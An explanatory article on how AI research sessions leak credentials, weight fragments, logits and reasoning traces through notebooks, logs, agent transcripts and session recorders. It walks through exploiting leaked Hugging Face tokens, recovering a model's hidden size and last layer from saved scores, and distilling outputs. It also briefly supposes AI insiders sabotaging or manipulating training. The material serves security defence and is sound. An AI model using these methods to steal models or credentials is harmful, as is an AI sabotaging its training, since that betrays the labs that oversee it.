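# How recordings of AI research sessions leak credentials, model artifacts and research secrets

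## What a recorded research session contains and where it is stored

A session recording is a stored record of what a person or program did in a computing session. It can hold text, keystrokes, screenshots or video. Security teams use these recordings to find and prove misuse of sensitive systems, and AI developers want similar records of the people and programs that build their models. But if a password or a piece of an unreleased model appeared on a researcher's screen, the recording contains a copy that somebody also has to protect.

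In a hypothetical but ordinary hour at an AI lab, a researcher connects to a remote machine and opens a Jupyter notebook, a document in which blocks of code, called cells, alternate with their results. The first cell loads a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights, the numbers a model learned in training. The second prints the model's configuration, such as its number of layers. The third prompts the model, which the lab has not released, for a few sample answers. The researcher then needs a dataset from another server, so they paste an access token into a fourth cell and print it to check that they copied all of it. The token is a credential that gives anyone who has it access to that server. The researcher saves the notebook, works for a while longer, then notices the token and deletes the cell.

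The cell no longer appears on the screen, but the token is still stored in many other places, along with a record of most of what else happened in that hour.

### The notebook file

Notebook files end in .ipynb, and Jupyter describes them as simple JSON documents, JSON being a common plain-text format for structured data. According to Jupyter's *The Notebook file format*, each code cell stores its code under `source`, a run number under `execution_count` and its results under `outputs`. Here is a made-up file with two of the researcher's cells, as it stood before the deletion:

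```json
{
  "nbformat": 4,
  "nbformat_minor": 5,
  "metadata": {},
  "cells": [
    {
      "cell_type": "code",
      "id": "config",
      "execution_count": 2,
      "metadata": {},
      "source": "model.config",
      "outputs": [{
        "output_type": "execute_result",
        "execution_count": 2,
        "metadata": {},
        "data": {"text/plain": "{'layers': 80, 'experts': 128}"}
      }]
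    },
    {
      "cell_type": "code",
      "id": "login",
      "execution_count": 4,
      "metadata": {"collapsed": true},
      "source": "token = 'EXAMPLE-93fk'\nprint(token)",
      "outputs": [{
        "output_type": "stream",
        "name": "stdout",
        "text": "EXAMPLE-93fk\n"
      }]
    }
  ]
}
```

Anyone who opens this file in a text editor can read the configuration and the token, even without access to Jupyter, the model or the remote machine. The token appears twice, in the code and in the output. The file also stores charts as images encoded in text. When a cell fails, the file stores the error message and the traceback, which lists the program steps that led to the failure.

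The `collapsed` setting in the second cell hides the output in the interface but doesn't protect it, because the text stays in the file.

Other ways of tidying up also remove less than a user might expect. The Python command `del token` removes the variable from the running program but not the printed output, which Jupyter has already stored as text in the file. Clearing the outputs removes the printed token, but a guest post on the blog of GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, points out that the pasted token remains in the code. Deleting the whole cell removes both, but not a copy printed by another cell, perhaps in an error message from a failed download.

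### Copies beside the notebook

Even a thorough deletion changes only one file. Jupyter also makes backups of notebooks, which it calls checkpoints, though they have nothing to do with model weights. By default, it keeps them in a folder named `.ipynb_checkpoints` next to the original. *What are ipynb Checkpoints?* (Shibata, 2026) describes each one as a snapshot of code and outputs from a manual save. Our researcher saved by hand while the token was still in the notebook and left the later deletion to the automatic save, so the backup still contains the token.

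Jupyter's collaboration extension, if a lab installs it, also saves every change to a document by default in a database file, `.jupyter_ystore.db`, so that the document's timeline survives between sessions and lost connections. The edit that pasted in the token can therefore remain there as an earlier step in the timeline. Jupyter tells users they can safely ignore this file but warns them not to commit it to version control, the shared archive where programmers keep their code.

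IPython, the interactive Python program on which Jupyter's standard Python setup builds, also keeps a command history, a database of the code that users enter. According to IPython's *Module* page on its history code, the database is stored by default in the user's IPython profile, so deleting the whole project folder normally leaves it in place. It stores outputs only if the user switches that option on, so by default it includes the line with the pasted token but not the printed configuration.

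### Server logs and agent transcripts

Server logs can separate code from results in the same way. Databricks, a cloud platform for data work, has an audit log that records the text of every notebook cell anyone runs, but it is off by default and an administrator has to turn it on. Databricks' *Enable verbose audit logs* lists a field for the command text and another for the result, and the result field is empty. When the audit log is on, the lab's log store, a searchable archive of activity records, receives the token but not the configuration or the sample answers.

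Knowing whether a recording captured inputs or outputs helps in working out what leaked. A log of inputs mostly exposes credentials, because people paste them into code. Model content tends to appear in outputs, so it leaks through notebook files, terminal recordings and screen video.

Logs can also contain credentials that nobody typed. OSV's *GHSA-p737-p57g-4cpr* (March 2022), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a case in Jupyter Server, the program behind the notebook's browser window. By default, the server wrote the user's login cookie to its log whenever it hit an internal error. That cookie is a session token, a temporary credential that proves the user has already logged in. Reading the log did not require administrator rights. Version 1.15.4 fixed the flaw.

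The researcher might also have given the hour's work to a coding agent, a program in which a language model runs commands and edits files. Claude Code, the agent made by the AI developer Anthropic, writes a transcript of each session to the user's disk, including file contents, command output and pasted text. If a command prints a credential, the transcript contains it. Anthropic warns that the transcripts are not encrypted and that only the operating system's file permissions protect them. The agent normally deletes transcripts after 30 days. However, a user who takes a heap snapshot, a dump of the program's memory for debugging, creates a file containing the full conversation and any credentials the program held. Neither the automatic clean-up nor the purge command available to the user deletes this file.

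### The recorder and what it produces

A dedicated session recorder also captures the screen. It usually runs on a gateway, a server that users must pass through to reach a sensitive machine. The products described here are made for administrators of corporate servers rather than AI researchers, but researchers reach remote machines over the same connections (SSH for terminals, RDP for remote desktops), and the recorder would capture a notebook as readily as anything else. Keeper Security's *Session recording and playback for privileged access* lists the usual outputs as screen video, a text log of terminal input and output, or both, depending on the connection.

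According to *Session recording* by Okta, which sells login and access software, the gateway writes temporary files while the user works. Afterwards, the customer either keeps the finished recording on the gateway or uploads it to cloud storage. Okta signs the recording so that an attacker cannot alter it unnoticed, but leaves storage and encryption to the customer.

Indexing makes recordings searchable, so reviewers don't have to watch thousands of hours of video. One Identity describes the process in its guide to an older version (6.0.1) of its recorder. For a terminal session, an indexer stores the captured text in a database, with one entry for each second of screen content. For a graphical session, it extracts the text from the image by optical character recognition and stores one entry per screenshot. It skips text that was on screen for less than a second. A token displayed for ten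 seconds can therefore become a searchable string, even if the original recording contained only images. According to the guide, the indexer handles more than 100 languages and can save screenshots of the search hits.

According to One Identity, customers who left screen text out of the index can have old recordings indexed again with text extraction switched on. The company also describes archiving the index separately, on a 30-day cycle. According to the version 6.0.1 guide, playing a recording in the browser generates a video file, and the desktop player can export the video, the screen text or the raw network traffic.

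AI analysis is the most recent addition to session recording. Citrix's *AI-powered insights for session recording* describes software that sends sampled video frames to a model that can read images, at an address the customer configures. The resulting report lists the sensitive data that appeared on screen, with API keys (credentials for programs) and source code among the default categories, and gives clickable timestamps for key events. An investigator could use the report to find the few relevant seconds in an hour of video without watching all of it, and so could a thief.

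Teleport's *Session Recording Summaries* describes a similar feature for terminal and database sessions, which is off until a customer enables it. Teleport then sends matching sessions to an inference provider (a service that runs language models), such as OpenAI or Amazon Bedrock. Users can search the summaries. Teleport also emits an event with a one-line description of each session, which customers can forward to their security monitoring system. Only users who can view a recording can view its full summary, but anyone with access to the monitoring system can read the forwarded description.

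Customers have some choice over who receives the text. Teleport lets them use a model on their own premises. Fudo Security's *AI Session Summary [BETA]* describes a product that analyses user behaviour with an internal model but relies on an external provider for written summaries. Encryption protects a stored recording, but a cloud model has to receive something it can read. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a setup in which Teleport stores recordings under a customer's own encryption key and then sends selected sessions to Bedrock.

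### Why labs record at all

Despite these risks, labs have strong reasons to record research sessions. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic aims to reach an "eyes on everything" state by January 1, 2027, in which it keeps central records of all its critical AI development and uses AI systems to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, human or AI. It wants to prevent theft and sabotage of its models and to make sure that nobody, including a model, has manipulated their training. Records help staff detect an incident while it is under way and provide evidence afterwards of who did what. They also make individuals accountable for their use of sensitive models. The public roadmap does not specify whether the records will include keystrokes or video. Centralising the records makes them easier to analyse, but it also gathers in one place what was previously scattered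 across many machines.

### Different readers, keys and lifetimes

A lab can keep its checkpoint on a restricted server, encrypt it and log every access, but those controls don't cover a value from the checkpoint once a notebook prints it. The printed copy has only the protection of the place where it is stored, which often has different readers, encryption keys and retention periods. For example, an auditor who isn't allowed to load the model may well be allowed to replay the session of a researcher with access to it.

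Retention periods differ even for a single session with a single vendor. Anthropic's *Data usage* lists a default of 30 days for Claude Code transcripts on the user's disk. Anthropic keeps a transcript for up to six months if the user agrees to share it after a satisfaction survey, and five years if the user sends it through the feedback command. Before the survey upload, the software masks known patterns of keys and tokens but leaves source code and file contents unchanged. The model configuration above contains none of these patterns, so it would be uploaded in full.

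Users can also extend these retention periods. The developer Simon Willison (2025), who had 379 megabytes of Claude Code logs, called the 30-day deletion "nasty" and published a setting that postpones it for 274 years. Users don't control every copy, however. On the Azure version of Databricks, the service retains its own copy of audit logs for up to a year for security and fraud analysis, according to Microsoft's *Diagnostic log reference*. In its *Audit log reference*, Databricks strongly discourages customers from moving audit logs off the platform because doing so can expose sensitive data.

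### What leaks, and to whom

How much any of this matters depends on the content, and the researcher's hour contained up to four kinds.

Of the material a recording can leak, credentials are the easiest to exploit and to cancel. Once the lab revokes a token, every copy stops working, including copies nobody knows about. Until then, a thief can use it to access far more than the recording shows.

**Weight fragments** appear when a researcher prints some of the model's weights. Nobody can revoke leaked weights, but a printout normally shows a tiny part of a large model, and a thief can do little with that part alone.

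**Model outputs**, such as the sample answers, reveal what an unreleased model can do. A large number of them can also help a competitor train an imitation of the model. Weights and outputs are both model artifacts, a term for anything that carries part of a model's value.

**Algorithmic insights** are knowledge of how to build or train a model that would save a competitor research effort. The configuration in the example fits on one line, and a person who has read it can remember it. A few seconds of video showing this kind of content may be worth nearly as much as the original file, and a leaked insight can't be revoked the way a token can.

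The possible readers also differ in how they get access. Outsiders have to break in, steal a login or find a copy that someone has left exposed, and they can probably use a live credential faster than anything else in the recording. Colleagues already have accounts, so a recording can expose one team's methods to people the lab deliberately kept off that project. Encrypted storage does not prevent this if the system decrypts the recording for anyone with a playback right, the permission to view or export it. Suppliers include the recorder's maker, the cloud host and the company whose model writes the summaries. Some cannot read what they handle. Keeper, for example, encrypts recordings with keys that its customers control. When a supplier does receive readable sessions, protecting the lab's secrets also depends on that supplier's staff, security and deletion schedule.

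## Credentials saved in notebook outputs

The researcher in the example above pasted a token straight into the code. A more careful researcher would keep it in an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to a program. The code then contains the variable's name instead of the token, but the notebook can still save the token in an output.

### From a printed variable to a private model

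Suppose this colleague wants to fetch an unreleased model from Hugging Face, a platform where developers store models and datasets, publicly or privately. The download fails, so they check their settings:

```python
import os
config = {"model": "lab/unreleased-model",
          "token": os.environ["HF_TOKEN"]}
config
```

When the last line of a cell is just a variable's name, Jupyter displays the variable's value. If that value contains a token, say `hf_EXAMPLE`, the next save writes the token to the notebook file.

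The colleague fixes the download, forgets the printed line and uploads the notebook to the code-sharing site GitHub. If the repository (the project's files and their past versions) is public, anyone can search it for text that begins with `hf_`, the prefix of Hugging Face tokens. Whoever finds the token can send Hugging Face a test request to see whether it still works, list the private models it gives access to, and download them without breaking into the lab's network.

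Whoever finds the token can read only one model if the lab restricted it to that model, but can read everything its owner can if the token carries the owner's full read permissions.

The cloud security company Wiz has documented, in separate cases, how a key can end up in a notebook's output and what a leaked token can expose. *Leaking Secrets in the Age of AI* describes a developer who correctly loaded a key for Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models, from the environment and then printed the loaded configuration in a notebook. *Exposure Report*, Wiz's later study of leading AI companies, describes a Hugging Face token that gave access to about 1,000 private models. Wiz found the token, which belonged to a company it did not have permission to name, in a deleted fork (a copy of a repository under another account) and does not specify whether the file was a notebook.

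### How often notebooks leak credentials

In the first study, Wiz spent a month scanning thousands of public repositories and found hundreds of working credentials. It chose repositories by how actively people were developing them rather than by popularity, and did not disclose the rest of its selection method.

Wiz counted only credentials it had validated. It doesn't describe its test, but *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method, used in its scan of about 10 million websites. The scanning software sent each provider a request that requires a login but changes nothing. For an AWS key, it asked AWS which account the key belonged to, and counted the key as valid if AWS accepted the request. The search patterns matched about 2 million strings, but the providers confirmed only 1,748. Nearly all the false matches came from one loose pattern for GitHub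 tokens, which also fits many ordinary tracking codes.

Among the credentials it validated, Wiz found notebooks to be "by far the most leak-prone file type", ahead of Python scripts and the `.env` files in which developers store settings. Wiz shows this lead in a chart but doesn't give a figure for it in the text. Wiz also doesn't say how many notebooks it scanned, so readers can't use the ranking to estimate the chance that a given notebook contains a working key.

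Wiz found keys in notebooks' code and comments, in printed variables, and in the output of debugging functions that list a program's settings. Failed cells also exposed file paths and network details, which could help an attacker even without a key. The credentials Wiz found most often in notebooks were for Hugging Face, followed by Azure OpenAI and Weights & Biases, a service that records training runs. Hugging Face and Weights & Biases credentials can give access to an AI lab's models or to the data and settings behind them.

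Wiz's *Exposure Report*, from November 2025, covered the private companies on the Forbes AI 50 list, except for a few with no GitHub presence. Wiz found verified leaks at 65% of the companies it examined. It searched places that ordinary scans skip, such as full version histories, deleted forks, logs of automated jobs and employees' personal repositories. One company had a leak despite having no public repositories of its own.

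At LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications, Wiz found several keys in Python, notebook and `.env` files, some with rights to manage the whole organisation's account. At the company with the 1,000 private models, employees had also leaked Weights & Biases keys that exposed training data for many of those models. The 65% figure for leaked credentials at AI companies covers every file type, so it doesn't show how many leaks came from notebooks.

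GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports a larger and newer count of 28.65 million new credentials in public GitHub commits (saved changes to a project) during 2025, 34% more than the year before. Public commits grew by 43% over the same period, so the number of credentials per commit fell slightly. But credentials for AI services rose by 81% to 1,275,105, growing much faster than commits.

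Like GitGuardian, Wiz sells software that finds leaked credentials, and its first study advertises its scanner. Both companies have an interest in reporting large numbers. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), a paper on how AI agents handle credentials, therefore separates vendor measurements from peer-reviewed research. The university study by Demir and colleagues supports the general picture, since it found working keys at banks and infrastructure providers, but it covers websites and not notebooks.

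A bigger limitation is that nearly all of these files were public. They show that notebooks capture working credentials, but not how often a private notebook or session recording reaches an outsider. The closest evidence on private material comes from GitGuardian, which found at least one credential in 32.2% of internal repositories and 5.6% of public ones. The internal repositories presumably belong to its customers, who may not be typical. GitGuardian attributes the difference to developers taking less care when they think only colleagues can see their work. If so, a lab's private recordings probably contain more credentials than public notebooks do, however likely those recordings are to be stolen.

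### How quickly leaked keys appear and how long they stay

For *How Bad Can It Git?* (2019), Meli, McNiece and Reaves monitored GitHub's search service for almost six months in 2017 and 2018, looking for keys with distinctive formats. They also uploaded test strings and timed how long each took to appear in search results. The median was 20 seconds, so a developer who notices a leaked key after a minute may already be too late to stop others from finding it.

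On a median day, the search found 1,793 different strings that looked like keys. Developers had removed about 6% of them after an hour and 19% after 16 days. None of the developers who removed a key but kept the repository had rewritten its history, so the key was still there in an earlier version.

For ethical reasons, Meli and colleagues never tried to log in with the keys, so some may have already stopped working. In their newer study of websites, Demir and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with working keys and looking for them in older copies of the same pages. They found that the keys had been exposed for 12 months on average.

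### Cleaning up the file

The simplest remedy is to clear a notebook's outputs before saving it. This would have worked in the example above, because the token was only in the output. Clearing outputs doesn't remove a key pasted into the code or credentials in existing backups. If the colleague clears the outputs after the first upload, GitHub still keeps the earlier version with the token.

On its own, Git, the version control software behind GitHub, gives teams no easy way to clear outputs automatically. Wiz points out that Git's list of files to ignore can only block a notebook or let it through, whether or not it contains outputs. Clearing also removes charts and results that colleagues may want, and it doesn't change any screen recording of the session.

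Pattern scanners are tools that search text for strings shaped like known credentials. They leave the useful outputs alone, but how much they catch depends heavily on what they scan. Here are three results for TruffleHog, a widely used scanner:

| Test | Material | Share of credentials found |
|---|---|---|
| Meli and colleagues | Keys newly uploaded to GitHub, 2017–18 | 25% |
| *Secrets That Survive Everything* | Running web applications | 37% |
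| *IssueGuard* | Problem reports on GitHub | 94% |

The first result concerns a much older version of the tool. In the second, from *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), TruffleHog found 71 of 194 credentials and still beat every other scanner of its type. In the third, from *IssueGuard* (2026), TruffleHog found almost all the credentials, but only 55% of its alerts were real. That paper presents a rival tool, so its authors had a reason to stress the false alarms. Even so, researchers will probably start ignoring the alerts if nearly half are false.

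None of these tests used notebooks, where scanners may miss credentials because of the characters around them. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) kept the type of credential the same and changed the characters at its end or just after it. Mishra's own scanner found at least 99.76% of credentials in ten settings, but only 52% when the credential ended in a hyphen. Gitleaks, another popular scanner, accepted only certain characters after a credential. When a different character followed, it missed every credential of six of the nine types it could otherwise detect. TruffleHog didn't have this weakness but covered the fewest types.

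A scanner that reads the raw notebook file could catch one copy of a token and miss another because different characters follow them. In the JSON shown in the previous section, a quotation mark follows the token in the code, but a backslash follows it in the output because JSON writes a line break as `\n`. A lab can test its scanner in a few minutes by planting fake tokens in both places.

Scanners also need a pattern for each provider. Wiz lists Weights & Biases, Perplexity and Groq among the AI services whose keys one or more popular scanners missed. Scanning only the company's own repositories misses employees' personal repositories, which held 56% of the credentials that Wiz linked to a company risk. Text scanners also can't read screenshots or video, which a later section covers.

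### Keeping the credential out of the notebook

Secret managers store credentials and release them to a program when it needs them. They are good at keeping credentials out of code, but a program that has received a credential can still print it. In the guest post on GitGuardian's blog, the tutorial's example fetches a credential from Amazon's secret manager and prints it on the next line. The post then says that readers' notebooks contain no secret, but anyone who runs the example as written will save the credential in the notebook's output.

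The post also recommends `getpass`, a Python function that hides a password while the user types it. This function has the same weakness because it returns ordinary text that a later cell can display.

Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Space is My Zone*, looked for this kind of error in 972,546 AI applications on Hugging Face and two similar platforms. They traced credentials from the platforms' recommended storage to commands that write to a log, and flagged 936 applications. They checked 500 of these by hand and found that 94 leaked credentials. Many of the others printed only the first few characters of a key, or printed it only after an error. If the sample is representative, about 176 of the 936 leaked. That is a small share of all the applications, but the developers of those that leaked had followed the official advice on storing credentials. The study covers application logs,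 but a printed credential would end up in a notebook's output in the same way.

If a token expires after an hour, a thief who steals last month's recordings can't use it. GitGuardian recommends switching wherever possible to short-lived tokens that are issued to each program as it needs them.

Short-lived tokens don't help much against someone who can read the output before the token expires. At one gigabit per second, a 140-gigabyte checkpoint takes about 19 minutes to download, so a token that lasts an hour gives an attacker enough time. Gu and colleagues found a leak of this kind on Hugging Face, which used 24-hour tokens to control access to some applications. Common web server software wrote those tokens into logs that any Hugging Face user could read. Of 1,807 public applications with remote development switched on, 15 leaked a token this way, and an attacker could use each token to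 change the application's code and steal its other credentials. Hugging Face had no way to cancel a token early, and the token kept working after the owner deleted the application.

### Revoking the credential

Revoking a credential disables every copy, so it is more reliable than trying to find and delete each one. GitGuardian studied data that malware had collected from 6,943 machines and found each working credential in about eight places on the same machine. Most of these machines were automated build servers, so the number may differ on a researcher's laptop, but the previous section describes a similar spread of copies around a single notebook.

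Many owners never revoke leaked credentials. When GitGuardian retested credentials that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, 64% still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian attributes this to owners' fear of breaking things, since several programs may rely on the same key and the owner may not know which ones. *Pushed by Accident* (Krause, Klemmer and colleagues, 2023) describes an extreme case in which Toyota took more than five years to disable a key that reached GitHub in 2017 and put the accounts of 296,019 customers at risk.

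Warnings help if they reach someone. Demir and colleagues emailed the owners of the keys they found, and about half of the exposed keys were gone within two weeks. Almost half of the reports Wiz sent to AI companies failed to arrive or got no answer. GitHub can alert some providers automatically, but most of those providers don't revoke the key on their own because that could interrupt a customer's service.

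Revoking a leaked token also doesn't remove copies of a model that someone has already downloaded. The lab still has to check the access logs for the whole time the token was exposed to find out what people used it to access.

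## What a notebook record of a model checkpoint gives away

A credential in a notebook can give a thief access to a lab's entire checkpoint. Without a working credential, the thief still has whatever the researcher displayed, which might be a useless fragment of the model or the result of months of experiments.

The calculations below show how much of a model a recording can hold, using the example of a hypothetical researcher who works with an unreleased model of 70 billion weights. The lab stores each weight in two bytes, so the checkpoint takes up 140 gigabytes. The model has 80 layers, each with seven large matrices (grids of weights), for a total of 560. Its hidden size, the length of the list of numbers each layer passes to the next, is 8,192.

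### Printing the weights

The researcher opens the checkpoint in PyTorch, a widely used library for building and training models, and prints every matrix. The output for each one looks something like this, with made-up numbers:

```
tensor([[ 0.0121, -0.0034,  0.0079,  ..., -0.0152,  0.0008,  0.0213],
        [-0.0067,  0.0190,  0.0042,  ...,  0.0031, -0.0118,  0.0005],
        [ 0.0088, -0.0146, -0.0023,  ...,  0.0174,  0.0061, -0.0097],
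        ...,
        [ 0.0015,  0.0109, -0.0201,  ..., -0.0044,  0.0136,  0.0072],
        [-0.0183,  0.0027,  0.0055,  ...,  0.0093, -0.0010, -0.0129],
        [ 0.0064, -0.0078,  0.0167,  ..., -0.0036,  0.0142,  0.0019]])
```

The dots stand for nearly all of the matrix. According to PyTorch's *torch.set_printoptions*, the library shortens anything with more than 1,000 numbers to the first three and last three along each dimension, printed with four digits of precision. A large matrix therefore shows six rows of six numbers, or 36 weights. All 560 matrices show 20,160 weights, about 3 in every 10 million. Nobody can run the model from those weights or use them to calculate the missing ones.

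A reader may learn more from the labels beside the numbers. A checkpoint usually pairs each matrix with a name, such as `layers.12.attention.query`, and printing the whole checkpoint prints the names too. A reader can use the names to count the layers and see what kinds of parts each layer contains.

Users can change the print settings, but the output soon becomes too large to handle. An 8,192 by 8,192 matrix has 67 million weights. At about nine characters per weight, including the comma and space, printing it would add 600 megabytes of text to the notebook and show only a thousandth of the model. Printing the whole model would take 630 gigabytes, more than four times the size of the checkpoint.

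### An hour of screen video

Video has a similar limit. Suppose the researcher's screen fits 50 lines of 200 characters and shows a completely new page every 30 seconds. An hour of video then contains 1.2 million legible characters. If the screen showed nothing but printed weights, the video would capture about 133,000 of them, or one in 500,000 of the model's weights.

Even if the display showed a full new page every second, the hour of video would contain 4 million weights, and showing the whole model would take two years of continuous video. Whoever had the video would also have to read every digit correctly.

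But 1.2 million characters is also about 200,000 words of English, so an hour of video that can't hold a useful part of the weights can still hold plenty of code, results and notes on how the lab trained them. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) judge that stealing full weights by watching screens or picking up stray signals would be impractical because of their size, while a few lines of code or a diagram might be enough to convey a valuable method.

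### Adapters and activations

Some model artifacts are small enough to fit in a notebook whole. One is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how an existing model behaves. Suppose a lab wants to adjust a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in a smaller model. It can train two thin matrices, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096, instead of retraining all 16.8 million weights. Their product is a full-sized matrix of changes, which the lab adds to the original. This rank-8 adapter has 65,536 weights, 1/256 as many as the original matrix.

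By default, PyTorch would print only 72 of those numbers, 36 from each thin matrix. If the researcher set it to print them all, the whole adapter would take up about 590 kilobytes of text, which a notebook can easily hold.

An adapter for one matrix is still only part of the full adapter. A rank-8 adapter for all 560 matrices in the 70-billion-weight model would have roughly 100 million numbers, given the matrix shapes common at that size. That is about 200 megabytes, so a thief would more likely find it as a saved file beside the notebook than as printed text. The adapter also works only with the model it was trained for. A thief with the complete adapter therefore has the lab's finished product if anyone can download that model, but can't run the adapter if the model is secret.

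Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes an input. In the hypothetical model, the activation for one token (a word or piece of a word) at one layer is a list of 8,192 numbers. PyTorch would show six of them. The full list would take 74 kilobytes, and its length would reveal the hidden size.

Activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes an input, mostly reveal the input and how the model represented it. Researchers read them with a probe, a small program trained on many labelled examples to recognise a property, such as whether a text is about chemistry. An outsider who can't run the model can't easily produce those examples, so a single stolen list of activations is probably of little use to them. A colleague who can run the model but has no access to the confidential test data could train a probe and use it to learn about that data from the recorded activations.

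### Token scores

Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Researchers save these scores to measure how confident a model is or to compare two versions of it. A large enough collection of logits reveals part of the model.

The last layer computes the scores from a hidden state, which is the model's condensed representation of the text so far. In the hypothetical model, the hidden state is a list of 8,192 numbers. The last layer is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it produces 100,000 scores. Together, these scores contain no more information than the 8,192 numbers they came from.

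A toy model with four tokens and a hidden size of two shows why this matters:

| Token | Row in the last layer | Score for hidden state (3, 1) | Score for hidden state (1, 2) | Score for hidden state (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 1, 1 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| D | 2, −1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Someone who sees only the scores can notice that the last column is the sum of the two before it. Any other hidden state would also produce a weighted sum of those two columns. Only two columns are independent, no matter how many are collected, so the hidden size must be two.

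Carlini, Paleka and colleagues turned this into an attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They placed many score lists side by side as the columns of a matrix Q. Each list is the last layer W multiplied by a hidden state, so Q = WH, where the columns of H are the hidden states. The number of independent columns in Q (its rank) can't exceed the hidden size, and it normally reaches that size once there are enough lists.

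Computers round numbers, so real columns never line up exactly. Carlini and colleagues therefore calculated how strongly the data varied in each independent direction and looked for a sudden drop. For Pythia-1.4B, a public model with a hidden size of 2,048, the drop appeared after slightly more than 2,048 lists. For LLaMA 65B, their estimate of the hidden size was within two of the true value, 8,192.

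The same calculation recovers the last layer, but the scores alone aren't enough to determine its exact weights. For example, doubling every weight in that layer and halving every hidden state would leave the scores unchanged, as would many other paired changes.

### What a thief would need, and what they would get

For the hypothetical model, an attacker would need slightly more than 8,192 full score lists. The model produces one list per token, so around 6,000 words of output could be enough if the researcher saved every score. Those lists would contain 820 million numbers and take up 1.6 gigabytes. Finding only the hidden size takes less data. Carlini and colleagues showed that scores for slightly more than 8,192 of the vocabulary's tokens in each list are sufficient, which would be 67 million numbers, or about 134 megabytes.

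An ordinary printout falls far short of this because PyTorch shows only six scores from each list. The risk lies in data files that researchers save during a session, and in any recording system that collects them with the notebook.

The recovered layer would have about 820 million weights, or 1.2% of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it, though they suggested it might help with other attacks. The hidden size gives a rough idea of the whole model's size, but a notebook with thousands of score lists may well also contain a printed configuration that gives the hidden size directly.

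Carlini and colleagues attacked models through the interfaces that companies sell to customers. The interfaces returned only the top few scores, so the attack on OpenAI's babbage model needed up to 4 million queries to find the hidden size. Even so, extracting the last layers of babbage and a smaller model, ada, cost under $20. OpenAI had given permission, and it and Google later changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Those changes don't protect full score lists in a lab's own files, which a thief who has the files can use without sending any queries.

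Rounding the saved scores probably wouldn't protect a model much. Carlini and colleagues found that storing a model's weights less precisely, in 8 or 4 bits, made no difference to finding the hidden size. Adding random noise to the scores did make the recovered last layer less accurate. They didn't test rounding the scores, but Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, measured the effect of noise on a toy model with a hidden size of 64. Noise of 0.0001, which is larger than the error from rounding to four decimal places, barely affected the recovered layer. Even with noise about as large as the scores, the hidden size was still recoverable. Real models may behave differently.

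Khilar also explains why the attack stops at the last layer. In one toy network, Khilar could change 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in a matrix below that layer without altering any output. An attacker couldn't recover those weights from any number of saved scores, because the outputs don't depend on them.

### Short lists and rankings

Saving fewer scores protects a model's last layer better than rounding them. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) shows that an approximate last layer can be recovered even without scores, from complete rankings of the vocabulary from most to least likely token. Sufficiently short lists of the top tokens prevent this, so a notebook that shows the five most likely next words doesn't expose the layer.

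Complete rankings can also help a lab investigate a theft. Finlayson and colleagues showed that a given model can produce only a tiny share of all possible rankings, and that other models almost never produce the same ones. If somebody posts a file and says it is the lab's secret model, the lab can check whether the file could have produced rankings saved earlier. A match is strong evidence that the leak is genuine, but a failed match could just mean that the thief altered the file slightly. After a single training step that changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, the altered model could no longer produce any of the 100 complete rankings the researchers tried. Storing the weights at lower precision also broke the match.

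Short lists of top-ranked tokens are much weaker evidence for telling models apart. To distinguish the public model Olmo 3 8B from its further-trained version, Finlayson and colleagues needed the top 2,481 tokens of the ranking they tested.

Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, recovered information about a small model's last layer from its chosen tokens alone. They could adjust the model's token scores and watch how its choices changed, which a thief with a stored transcript can't do.

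However, even short score lists can expose an input. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images. The top scores could reveal details of the image unrelated to the question, and in some cases they revealed as much as a direct reading of the model's activations. If a lab tests a model on confidential images and then deletes the images, the saved scores may still reveal some of their content.

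### Outputs as training data

A competitor can use a model's text with much less analysis than its scores require, by training another model to imitate the text. This technique is called distillation. The most useful texts are often reasoning traces, in which a model works through a problem step by step before it answers.

For *s1* (2025), researchers from Stanford and the University of Washington gathered 59,000 examples and selected 1,000 for training. The reasoning traces came from a Google Gemini model. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a review of the field, describes how the researchers used the 1,000 examples to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an openly available model. Training took 26 minutes on sixteen H100 chips and cost a few tens of dollars. The resulting model reasoned well, and its accuracy rose as it spent longer on a problem.

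*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) disputes the explanation for that last result. Models showed the same pattern whether or not they had learned from another model's traces, and it came mainly from cutting their reasoning short. But the paper doesn't dispute that training on the 1,000 examples produced a strong model. Qwen's existing ability helped, so a thief would also need a good model to start from, but many are free to download.

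If each trace is 20,000 characters long, 1,000 of them are 20 megabytes. A few notebooks could hold them all, and PyTorch's limit on printed numbers doesn't apply to text. At the pace assumed earlier, an hour of video would show about 60 traces. A month of recordings from a team that tests a model on hard problems could contain a training set of this size, with questions already chosen by experts.

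Competitors have also gone after outputs on a far larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed them to three Chinese AI developers:

| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
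| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding, tool use |

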